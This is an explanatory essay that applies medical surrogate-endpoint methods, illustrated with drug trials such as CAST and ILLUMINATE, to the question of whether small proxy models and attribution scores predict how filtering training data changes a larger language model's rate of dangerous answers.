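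Their requirement for a surrogate is causal necessity: the treatment can affect the true endpoint only if it affects the surrogate. In patients whose blood pressure the drug would leave unchanged, it must not change the risk of stroke either. Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens extended the idea in 2008 by asking how the effect on the true endpoint varies with the effect on the surrogate. Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022), in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, give the basic curve as

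E[ T(1) − T(0) | S(1) − S(0) = s ]

The treatment's average effect on the true endpoint should be zero in the stratum where its effect on the surrogate, s, is zero. Gilbert and Hudgens also require causal sufficiency, which means that the treatment has an average effect on the true endpoint in any stratum where its effect on the surrogate is large enough.

Comparing the data's effect on the small model with its effect on the larger one suits attribution because both models respond to the same data, and the small model's behaviour does not cause the larger model's. Lowering the small model's rate without changing the data would not affect the larger model. High blood pressure, by contrast, is thought to help cause strokes, so one can ask how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering it.

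The case histories violate causal necessity because removing them lowers the larger model's rate by three points but leaves the small model's rate unchanged in both halves. If the company removes both kinds of example together, however, the small model's rate changes in every pair, so there is no group in which to check causal necessity. The small model then meets the requirements, even though its rate falls by two points when the larger model's falls by five. Principal surrogacy can therefore miss an error in effect size that Prentice's test detects. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites more extreme constructed cases, including a surrogate that satisfies the criterion but is useless as a predictor.

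### Observing both potential outcomes

The main difficulty in medicine is that each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1), the patient's surrogate values without and with the drug. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal the joint distribution of a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint.

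*Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) reviews the assumptions and special designs that researchers therefore use. In an HIV vaccine trial, healthy volunteers who receive a placebo have no immune response to HIV, so S(0) is the same known value for everyone. At the end of the trial, researchers can vaccinate the uninfected placebo group and measure the response they would have had if vaccinated earlier. Crossover trials come closest to observing everything, since each patient receives the drug and the placebo in turn. But they work only if the first treatment wears off and the outcome is temporary, such as an outburst of temper rather than death.

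Researchers can do the equivalent for a model by fixing the seed and training it twice at each of the two sizes, once with the suspect documents and once with their weight set to zero. They then have S(0), S(1), T(0) and T(1) for every pair of models and can plot the change in the larger model against the change in the smaller one. They don't need the HIV trial's assumptions, and they don't have to wait for the first treatment to wear off.

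Sharing a seed makes runs of the same model with and without the documents comparable, but it does not match the small model to the larger one, because their parameters differ. The two models still need to share their other training data. Even runs with the same seed drift apart over long training, so part of the difference between them may have little to do with the content of the documents. To measure this drift, researchers can remove random sets of equally many documents, keep the seed the same, and see how much the behaviour changes. Since two measured rates will seldom be identical, "no effect on the small model" can be defined in practice as a change within the range these random removals produce.

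A proxy that passes on average can also hide harm in individual cases. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, constructed two examples with binary outcomes, one satisfying Prentice's main condition and the other satisfying the principal-stratum condition. In both, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate but worsens the true endpoint for 23.5% of individuals. In the first, it still improves the true endpoint by three percentage points on average. Paired runs would reveal such cases directly, because each larger model can be compared before and after the change. This matters to a developer who will release only one model.

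### What a pass permits

To test its small model in this way, the health-advice company has to retrain the larger one, so it no longer needs a surrogate for that removal. A pass is useful for the next removal. Prentice allows some extension of this kind, suggesting that a surrogate validated for one standard mammography programme might serve for a range of similar ones. If the small model passes when the company removes 1,000 tips, the company could reasonably use it to check a revised filter that removes 800 or 1,200 similar tips, provided the two model sizes and the training process stay the same.

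Even there, Prentice's criteria support only the conclusion that the removal has some effect on the larger model, but the company needs the rate to fall by more than two points. It can predict the larger model's change from the small model's by using the ratio of the two effects it measured, but one comparison doesn't show how much that ratio varies. To estimate that variation, the company would have to measure the trial-level association across many interventions and settings.

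*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. For attribution, they are most useful for rejecting a proxy. If removing documents changes the larger model but not the small one, and seed noise cannot explain the difference, that one setting shows that the small model is unsafe for judging that kind of document. Passing in one setting does not validate the proxy for other kinds of document, other behaviours or larger models. Even if it passes with models of 100 million and 1 billion parameters, a kind of document could still start to matter at 10 billion.

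## How trusted surrogates failed in medicine

Doctors have repeatedly adopted drugs because they improved a surrogate, then learned from larger trials that the drugs did not help patients or even killed some of them. The surrogates were reasonable choices because they correlated with the true endpoint and researchers could explain why. People trust attribution scores for large models for similar reasons, based on correlations from other settings and a plausible explanation of why the method should work.

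In 1996, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures by cause. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints their four patterns:

- The surrogate is not on the causal path by which the disease harms patients.
- The disease does harm by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
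- The treatment works by a path that the surrogate does not reflect.
- The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process.

### Harm that the surrogate does not register

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats. More than 250,000 Americans a year were taking them for this purpose (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its investigators compared the drugs with placebo only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so they knew beforehand that the drugs worked on the surrogate.

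NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. These death rates are 8.3% and 3.5%, so the common claim that the drugs tripled the death rate, which also appears in DeMets, Psaty and Fleming's *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, slightly overstates the final counts. At the trial's rates, if 250,000 people took the drugs for ten months, there would be about 12,000 extra deaths. Most of the excess deaths in the trial came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, but the investigators could not establish the mechanism.

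Torcetrapib failed despite improving two surrogates, HDL and LDL cholesterol. People with low HDL have more heart disease even when statins have reduced their LDL. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took a statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. But the risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% interval 14% to 119%), and the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, according to NEJM Journal Watch, but it ended after a median of 550 days.

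LDL became a trusted surrogate through trials of statins, and Fleming and Powers use torcetrapib to warn against assuming that a surrogate trusted for one class of drugs will work for another. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which seemed likely to explain some of the deaths. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than the others. This does not rule out blood pressure as a cause, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with. It is also possible that raising HDL does not help. Dalcetrapib, another drug of the same class, later raised HDL by about 30% in a trial of almost 16,000 patients without reducing cardiovascular events.

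In the ACCORD trial, blood sugar succeeded as a surrogate for one endpoint and failed for another. People with diabetes have more heart disease when their blood sugar is higher, so lowering it further seemed likely to protect them. The trial randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. Ma and colleagues describe the targets for glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, as below 6% in the intensive group and 7% to 7.9% in the standard group. Intensive treatment lowered it by about one percentage point more than standard treatment did. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years, when 257 patients in that group and 203 in the standard group had died. Fleming and Powers suggest that dangerously low blood sugar may have contributed to the additional deaths. But in a substudy of eye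 disease, damage to the retina progressed in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group. A surrogate is therefore valid only for a stated endpoint, just as an attribution score is correct only for a stated target effect.

A filter could do similar harm by removing something useful along with the bad advice. Suppose the health-advice company's data include safety leaflets that name an overdose in order to warn against it. A score based on the loss for a dangerous answer could rank these leaflets highly, because training on them makes the drug's name and the dose more probable. Removing them would take away text that taught the model to refuse. The closest measured case is Dai and colleagues' grammar experiment, in which removing the high-scoring sentences for one phenomenon barely affected the others, but those phenomena do not oppose each other as a warning opposes bad advice.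 A query that contrasts harmful with harmless answers, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, should reduce the risk, because the leaflets also make harmless answers more probable.

### Surrogates off the causal path

Pregnant women with HIV who have a low CD4 count, a measure of certain immune cells, are more likely to infect their babies. The drug interleukin-2 can raise the count, but Fleming and Powers argue that giving it late in pregnancy would not protect the baby. The amount of virus in the mother's blood influences both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission, and interleukin-2 would change only the count.

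It is less clear whether tumour shrinkage lies on the causal path. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours don't. Shrinkage may prolong life, or it may only identify stronger patients who would have lived longer anyway. In February 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval to melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate until a larger trial confirms the benefit. The evidence for Pepaxto was that the cancer had responded in 24% of 97 patients for whom several other drugs had failed.

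In the confirmatory trial, OCEAN, 495 patients received either the new drug or an established one, pomalidomide. The new drug delayed progression of the cancer (a median of 6.8 months, against 4.9 with pomalidomide), but median survival was shorter, at 19.8 months against 25.0. The survival difference could be due to chance (hazard ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.44), so the trial does not prove that the drug shortened lives. But it also failed to confirm a benefit, and the FDA withdrew the approval in February 2024.

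A small proxy model is also off the causal path. It is related to the larger model through their shared training data, much as the CD4 count and the risk of transmission are related through the virus. The proxy can work when an intervention acts through the training data in the same way at both sizes, but it fails when the intervention affects something specific to the small model. In a hypothetical example, removing 1,000 long documents might improve a small model's answers only because it frees some of that model's limited capacity, which would not help a larger model with capacity to spare.

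Scores that count shared words have a related problem. Dai and colleagues' comparison with BM25, one such score, showed that documents can resemble a behaviour without contributing much to it.

### Several paths to the same outcome

A trial in Sweden compared two vaccines against whooping cough. SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures, but it prevented only 58% of cases, while Aventis Pasteur's prevented 85%. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that Aventis Pasteur's vaccine provoked additional immune responses that these measures did not capture.

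A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease suffer repeated infections because some of their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. In a trial, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing. The researchers had considered using bacterial killing as the primary endpoint. If they had used it, they would probably have rejected an effective treatment.

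Fluoride increases bone density, apparently at the expense of another component of bone strength. Osteoporosis reduces bone density and makes fractures more likely. Doctors had used fluoride to treat it for over 30 years, according to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In a four-year trial of 202 women who already had osteoporosis and spinal fractures, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35% compared with placebo. The two groups had similar numbers of new spinal fractures, but the fluoride group had 72 other fractures, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The new bone may have been dense but weak. In *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) combined the results of several trials and also found no reduction in spinal fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses.

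The timing of a measurement can also matter. In one trial, the drug reteplase restored blood flow within 90 minutes of treatment in 60% of heart attack patients, compared with 45% for the older drug alteplase. But in a trial of 15,000 patients, slightly more died on reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%). When researchers re-examined the first trial, they found that reteplase had restored flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

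Language models can still learn a fact when one path to it is blocked. Sindlinger and colleagues' models learned most of the facts whose obvious supporting sentences were missing. Missed benefits are so far only suspected. The top-ranked passages can change with model size, so a small model might show no improvement when a developer removes documents that matter to a large one.

The parallel with fluoride is hypothetical. Filtering could make a model less likely to produce one particular dangerous answer, and so raise the loss on it, while the model still gave the same advice in other words. A developer would discover this by measuring the rate of dangerous answers, but not by measuring the loss on the original answer. A developer who measures the filtered model directly after fine-tuning and then trains it further could also be misled, because the later training might restore the behaviour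 or remove it from the unfiltered model too.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still do more harm than good. Suppose each unit of a surrogate causes 1 unit of harm, and a drug lowers the surrogate by 2 units. This prevents 2 units of harm, but if the drug also causes 3 units in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate, total harm rises by 1 unit.

In the earlier notation, with S for the surrogate, T for the true endpoint and higher values worse for both, the surrogate paradox is

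E[S(1)] < E[S(0)] but E[T(1)] > E[T(0)], although raising S raises T

Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named the paradox in 2007 and showed that it can occur when the treatment acts only through the surrogate. This can happen, for example, if a drug affects two groups of patients differently.

| | 80% of patients | 20% of patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the surrogate | −2 | +1 | −1.4 |
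| Harm per unit of the surrogate | 1 | 10 | |
| Change in harm | −2 | +10 | +0.4 |

The drug lowers the surrogate on average but increases average harm, even though lowering the surrogate would help everyone. The health-advice company could face a similar problem if its filter improved answers to thousands of everyday questions but worsened answers about overdoses, where mistakes do far more harm.

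A third cause of the paradox is a factor that affects both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Patients with kidney failure often have a low haematocrit, the share of their blood made up of red cells. The Normal Hematocrit Trial gave 1,233 of these patients either a standard or a high dose of Epogen, a drug that raises haematocrit. Across both groups, patients with a haematocrit 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Sicker patients probably responded less to the drug, which would explain why patients with a low haematocrit died more often. The higher dose also made blood clots more likely.

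Chen, Geng and Jia gave conditions that exclude the paradox when the treatment acts only through the surrogate. In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele published more general conditions, which allow a direct path as long as it does no harm. Z again indicates treatment, and W stands for everything that influences both the surrogate and the true endpoint. With higher values still meaning worse outcomes, the conditions are:

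1. E[T | Z, S, W] never falls as S rises, and it is no higher for treated than for untreated patients with the same S and W.
2. P(S > s | Z = 1, W) ≤ P(S > s | Z = 0, W) for every value s and every W.

These conditions are enough because the treatment's effect on patients with a given W can be split into two changes, neither of which raises average harm. First, untreated patients are given the surrogate values they would have under treatment. These values tend to be lower by the second condition, so average harm can't rise by the first. Then the treatment's direct effect is added, which can't increase harm either, again by the first condition. The drug that directly adds 3 units of harm violates the first condition. The drug in the table violates the second because it raises the surrogate in a fifth of patients.

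Researchers usually cannot measure all of W, so they cannot confirm that these conditions hold. Ma and colleagues restate a version by Zhenguo Wu, Ping He and Zhi Geng that uses only measured quantities. If a randomised treatment makes the surrogate no more likely to exceed any given level, the paradox is impossible under two conditions. In at least one of the two groups, the true endpoint must never improve as the surrogate rises, and treated patients must do no worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Checking these conditions requires data on the true endpoint, which would already show whether the treatment did harm.

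For that reason, *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates how likely the paradox is in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. The method uses earlier trials to estimate the curve relating the surrogate to the true endpoint, and how much that curve varies between trials. It then simulates many possible outcomes for the new trial and calculates the share in which the treatment does harm. The estimate depends on the new trial resembling the earlier ones. Statin trials, for example, would have given false reassurance about torcetrapib because they did not reflect its particular side effects.

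### What set the successes apart

These cases do not show how often surrogates fail. Researchers discover a failure only when they measure the true endpoint, and they cite the most dramatic failures repeatedly. Some surrogates have also brought effective drugs to patients years earlier. Hsiao and Parast give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA first approved because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of abnormal cells. Longer studies confirmed that it prolonged survival.

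Blood pressure is the best-supported surrogate. In June 2005, an FDA advisory committee reviewed randomised trials with about 500,000 patients. Across the large trials, larger reductions in blood pressure reliably went with larger reductions in the odds of a major cardiovascular event. HDL and irregular heartbeats had also correlated with outcomes in patients and had a plausible biological explanation, but no collection of trials had shown that treatments which improved these surrogates also improved outcomes.

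The reviewers examined each class of blood pressure drug separately, including diuretics, beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors, because each class could have its own side effects. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on strokes very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly. In attribution, types of document, such as the company's tips and case histories, correspond to drug classes, and behaviours correspond to endpoints.

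HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is a successful surrogate with weaker support. Analyses of trials with more than 5,000 patients found that those whose viral load fell further were less likely to become ill or die. These analyses compared patients with one another, as did the evidence that made tumour shrinkage look convincing. Viral load has the advantage that the virus causes the disease and the drugs attack the virus directly. Fleming and Powers still rank it below blood pressure. They consider it reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but only when the reduction is large and lasting, and only for some kinds of treatment.

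### How training runs differ from patients

Researchers can repeat a training run under conditions they choose, which helps them find out why a proxy failed. The CAST investigators had to stop the drugs once the extra deaths became apparent, and the mechanism remained unknown. If the health-advice company suspects that its filter is removing useful warnings, it can train small models with both the tips and the leaflets, with only the leaflets, with only the tips, and with neither. Comparing the four versions would show whether losing the leaflets does harm and whether that harm outweighs the benefit of losing the tips. Researchers can also control much of what W stands for, such as the rest of the training data, and check VanderWeele's conditions more directly than a clinical trial allows. This advantage is greatest for small models, which a developer can train many times.

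Models also change much faster than human biology. The blood pressure trials accumulated over decades, and the older ones are still informative because human circulation hasn't changed. Developers may change a model's architecture, data and training methods within months, and any of these could alter how well a small model predicts a large one. Researchers therefore have to accumulate trials quickly, and results from older models may become less informative each time the training methods change.

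## Testing a proxy across many settings

The best evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate came from comparing treatment effects across many trials. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, and Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical method. Analysts estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint in each trial, plot each trial as a point, and fit a regression to measure how well the first effect predicts the second.

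### The two-level model

The first level describes patients within a trial. With Z again indicating treatment, patient j in trial i has

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + error

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + error

These are the first two regressions from Prentice's test, except that each trial now has its own effects, α_i on the surrogate and β_i on the true endpoint. The second level describes how those effects vary between trials. Let α and β be their averages, d_aa and d_bb their variances, and d_ab their covariance. The trial-level association is then

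R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

which is the share of the variation in true effects that the surrogate effects account for. (The full version also uses the surrogate's average level in untreated patients as a predictor.)

Now suppose that a new trial measures only the surrogate and finds an effect α₀. The model predicts the effect on the true endpoint, with a variance that shrinks as the association gets stronger:

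predicted β₀ = β + (d_ab / d_aa)(α₀ − α)

variance = d_bb (1 − R²_trial)

A frontier developer is in the same position as the people running that new trial, with a proxy but no measured retraining effect. This rules out some newer methods, which need true outcomes from the same population. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, for example, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) use a sample of such outcomes to correct an AI model's predictions, and their estimates are never less precise than ones based on the true outcomes alone.

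Buyse and colleagues tried their method on four trials that compared two chemotherapy regimens for ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival. Four points are too few for a regression, so the researchers treated each centre in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 points and an R²_trial of 0.94.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Some centres had very few patients, and the same patients supplied both effects, so a few unusually healthy patients in one group would shift both. A version of the model that separates this sampling error from real differences between trials gave 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017. The researchers also used the centres to predict the effects on survival in the two smaller trials. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted effects were 0.17 and 0.10,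 and the measured effects were 0.14 and 0.03. With standard errors of 0.13 to 0.22, even a poor surrogate could have come this close.

All four trials compared the same two regimens. Buyse and colleagues describe applying such a result to a new treatment as a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology.

### Why LDS cannot replace this test

For a second example, Buyse and colleagues used a single trial in macular degeneration, an eye disease. They tested vision after six months as a surrogate for vision after a year across the trial's 36 centres. R²_trial was 0.69, which they considered too low. An LDS test has the same structure because its many points, one for each random subset, all come from one setting.

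To see what is missing, let α_ij be the effect of intervention j on the proxy in setting i, and β_ij the retraining effect:

β_ij = a_i + b_i α_ij + e_ij

The LDS is high when the scatter e is small compared with the spread of effects within one setting. It doesn't depend on the intercept a_i, or on the slope b_i if that is positive, but both can change between settings. Suppose attribution scores predict that three filters will lower the rate of dangerous answers by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. In one setting, retraining lowers it by exactly those amounts. In another, it lowers the rate by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 points. The scores rank the filters perfectly in both settings, but a developer who relied on the first would expect the third filter to lower the rate by 6 points in the second, where it lowers it by only 1.2. Averaging the LDS over more settings would not reveal this difference in the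 size of the effects.

Differences in slope can easily matter more than the scatter. Suppose slopes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the scatter is 1 point, and a filter lowers the proxy by 8 points. In a setting whose slope is known, the typical prediction error is about 1 point. In a new setting, it is √(1² + (0.3 × 8)²) = 2.6 points.

### The surrogate threshold effect

R²_trial has no units, so it does not show whether a particular result is good enough to act on. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, with stated confidence, a nonzero effect on the true endpoint.

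Suppose a regression across settings has an intercept of zero, a slope of 0.8 and a residual standard deviation of 3 percentage points. (The slope and residual standard deviation would take these values if both effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and R²_trial were 0.64.) When the proxy falls by s points, the 95% prediction interval for the fall in the target is 0.8s ± 1.96 × 3, or 0.8s ± 5.88. The lower end of this interval is zero when s = 7.35, so the proxy must fall by more than about 7.4 points before we can be confident that the bad behaviour will fall at all.

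This proxy would be useless to the health-advice company. Only 3% of its model's answers are dangerous, so the rate cannot fall by 7.4 points. The company needs a fall of more than two points. If a small model's rate fell by 2.8 points, the predicted fall in the larger model would be 2.24 points, and the residual standard deviation would have to be below about 0.12 points to predict a fall of more than two with the same confidence. Settings in which bad behaviour is common may therefore be of little use for predicting effects on rare behaviour if the effects are measured in percentage points. The relationship might be more stable in log-odds, but that would have to be tested separately.

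Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, divide the prediction error into three parts. The first comes from measuring the surrogate imperfectly in the new trial, and a larger trial reduces it. The second comes from estimating the regression from a limited number of trials. The third would remain even with unlimited data, and only a better surrogate can reduce it. The calculation above includes only the third part. The table adds the second, assuming that the estimates stay the same and that the drops in the proxy average 6 points with a standard deviation of 5.

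| Number of settings | Surrogate threshold effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 settings, but estimating R²_trial precisely takes more. With 20 settings and an estimate of 0.64, its 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.84.

These thresholds assume that the scatter is the same for small and large effects. If slopes differ between settings, the scatter grows with the effect. If the standard deviation of the slopes exceeds 0.8/1.96 = 0.41, no threshold exists, because a larger drop in the proxy increases the uncertainty faster than the predicted benefit.

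A worthless proxy can look excellent when it is tested in very few settings. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five schizophrenia trials, using a 30-item symptom scale as a surrogate for the doctor's overall impression of the patient's improvement. R²_trial was 0.96 when each trial was one point, but 0.59 when each of the 176 investigators was one point. The regression had two predictors, so five points would produce an average R² of 0.5 even if the effects were unrelated. The lower figure isn't fully reliable either, because some investigators treated only two patients.

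### The same problem in language-model products

None of the retraining checks described earlier includes a regression of this kind across settings. The closest work on language models concerns product changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines whether a company that rewrites a prompt or replaces a model can release the change based on an offline evaluation, without an A/B test in which users randomly receive the old or the new version. The evaluation is the surrogate, users' behaviour is the true endpoint, and each product change corresponds to a trial.

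Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's condition within every trial and have no trial-level association, and that the reverse can also happen. In the first construction, every change raises the evaluation score by 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds. But a higher score improves the outcome for half of the changes and worsens it for the others, with slopes chosen so that the total effect is always +1 or −1. The gain in the score therefore doesn't predict whether a change helped. In the second construction, each change has equal effects on the score and the outcome, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the direction of the effect on the outcome. But individual scores are noisy, so the treatment still helps predict the outcome when the score is known, and Prentice's condition fails.

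The examples are artificial, but a realistic version of the first could occur in attribution. A small model could pass the within-setting test in three settings even though its relationship to the larger model is different in each.

Measurement noise makes the trial-level association look weaker than it is. Spearman's attenuation applies here to both effects:

measured R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R²

where κ_S and κ_T are the shares of the variance in the measured effects that reflect real differences. In Schultzberg's main example, these are 0.8 for the evaluation and 0.5 for the outcome, so a true R² of 0.6 would read as 0.24. As with LDS, the correction subtracts the noise variance, here from both measured variances, and leaves the covariance alone.

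Leaving the covariance uncorrected is valid only if the errors in the two measurements are independent. In Schultzberg's simulations, errors that correlated at 0.3 raised the average estimate of R² to 0.86 when the true value was 0.60. Errors could also correlate in attribution if researchers computed scores from the same model they used as the unfiltered baseline. A random seed that happened to make this model more dangerous could increase both the predicted and the measured drop. Scores and baselines should therefore come from different training runs.

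A shared grader is another source of correlated error. In one of Schultzberg's examples, an AI judge recognises good answers 87% of the time when they come from the changed system, instead of 90%. This turns a true improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Asking more questions makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If filtering changed the style of a small and a large model in similar ways, the same grading bias could appear in both and make the small model seem a better proxy than it is.

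### When a proxy can replace a test

Schultzberg turns the regression into a rule with three outcomes. The company ships a change if the probability that it fails to help users is at most 10%, abandons it if the probability that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In the main example, the company ships a change if the evaluation score improves by at least 2.94 points and abandons it if the score falls by at least 3.02. Even with a true R² of 0.6, only a fifth of the changes avoid an A/B test, with 14% shipped and 6% abandoned.

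These figures assume the company knows the true regression. In simulations with the same R² and a 5% limit on the share of shipped releases that were harmful or useless, that share stayed below the limit on average. But it exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated datasets with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400. An attribution study is unlikely to have that many settings.

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for its articles. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the true endpoint was the share of people who clicked. Across 183 comparisons, the effects on both the rating and the click rate were measured fairly precisely, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify shipping a change, so under the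 rule all 183 changes had to go to an A/B test.

This is a weak test of evaluations in general, because clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks. Schultzberg chose that mismatch to show that precise measurements can still make a poor surrogate. The example does show the rule rejecting such a surrogate. A frontier developer whose proxy was rejected would have no affordable test to use instead.

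The past data must also include changes that looked unpromising. If a company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an earlier evaluation, the noise correction can subtract more variance than the remaining data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R² is then 1 when the true value is 0.6. Attribution researchers would create a similar problem if the only documents they removed before retraining were those their scores rank highest. After adopting the rule, a developer must still occasionally audit changes the rule would approve, so that results for them keep coming in.

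### Pooling different kinds of setting

A regression across settings can show a strong association that does not exist within any one kind of setting. Schultzberg constructs two classes of intervention in which the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so

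R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

In attribution, one class might be planted backdoors, where the predicted and measured effects of removing a few documents are both large. The other might be diffuse tendencies such as flattery, where both effects are small. Pooling the two classes would make the scores seem accurate, even though nobody could use them to tell a good filter from a bad one within either class.

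Researchers should therefore define the classes before looking at the results, and compare the slopes between them. This won't catch every problem. In another simulation, a fifth of the interventions belonged to a hidden group with a weaker relationship. The estimated R² (0.34) was close to the true value (0.33), but 26% of the changes shipped under the rule failed to help, well above the limit of 10%.

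Analysing each class separately leaves few settings in each. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a compromise for classes of drugs. Each class has its own slope and intercept, but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution, so estimates for classes with little data also draw on data from the others. Suppose slopes average 0.8 across classes with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a class with few settings has an estimated slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3. Because the standard deviation and standard error are equal, the model would weight the two values equally and put the slope at about 0.5. This is reasonable if the class resembles the others, but if flattery works differently from backdoors, the adjustment makes the scores look better than they are.

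### An accepted surrogate in myeloma

Regulators already act on evidence from this method. Tests for minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma check whether cancer cells are still detectable after treatment, for example at a threshold of one in 10,000 cells. In April 2024, an FDA advisory committee considered two meta-analyses of this measure, and myeloma drugs can now receive accelerated approval based on it.

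No official guideline specifies how strong the association must be, so one of the two research teams set its own criteria, described in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026). The team estimated the trial-level R² in two ways. For full validation, at least one estimate had to exceed 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6, and neither could be below 0.7. Patients without detectable cancer also had to do better than the others, with an odds ratio above 3. A surrogate that failed at the trial level could still count as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the standard for accelerated approval, if the odds ratio was high enough.

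Ge and colleagues tested these estimates on simulated sets of 10, 20 or 30 trials. On average, the estimates were about 0.25 too low when the true R² was 0.95 and about 0.1 too high when it was 0.30. The odds ratio estimates were much less accurate. When the surrogate and survival were unrelated within patients, so that the true odds ratio was 1, the average estimate was 5.6. A surrogate with no value could therefore qualify by the easier route to acceptance.

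The equivalent mistake in attribution would be to accept a high LDS as a substitute for evidence across settings. Before trusting the results of a planned analysis, researchers can also simulate it with the number of settings they are able to test, as Ge and colleagues did.

### Combining several proxies

A developer may have several proxies for the same effect, such as attribution scores, the behaviour of a retrained small model and the probability that the small model gives to dangerous answers. A surrogate index combines them into one number, a regression's prediction of the true outcome. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, treat this number as a new surrogate and test it across trials in the usual way. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other way of reducing the measurements to one number gives a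 higher trial-level association. They illustrate the method with antibody measurements from COVID-19 vaccine trials.

Such an index might have detected the effect of the health-advice company's case histories, which the small model's rate of dangerous answers missed. But with only 20 or so settings, a regression with many proxies can fit noise. Two or three proxies are safer, and the index should be tested on settings that weren't used to fit it.

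Stijven and Gilbert also state an assumption that most such analyses leave implicit, that the trials are independent draws from a population of possible trials and the conclusions apply only to that population. In their example, that population is the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. A good result would not justify relying on antibodies for a vaccine that works differently or for a new variant of the virus.

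### The risk of harm in a new setting

The same regression gives the probability that a filter which improves the proxy will make the target worse. With a slope of 0.8 and a residual standard deviation of 3 points, a 3-point drop in the proxy predicts a 2.4-point drop in the target, but the probability that the target gets worse is still 21%. At the threshold of 7.35 points, that probability is 2.5%.

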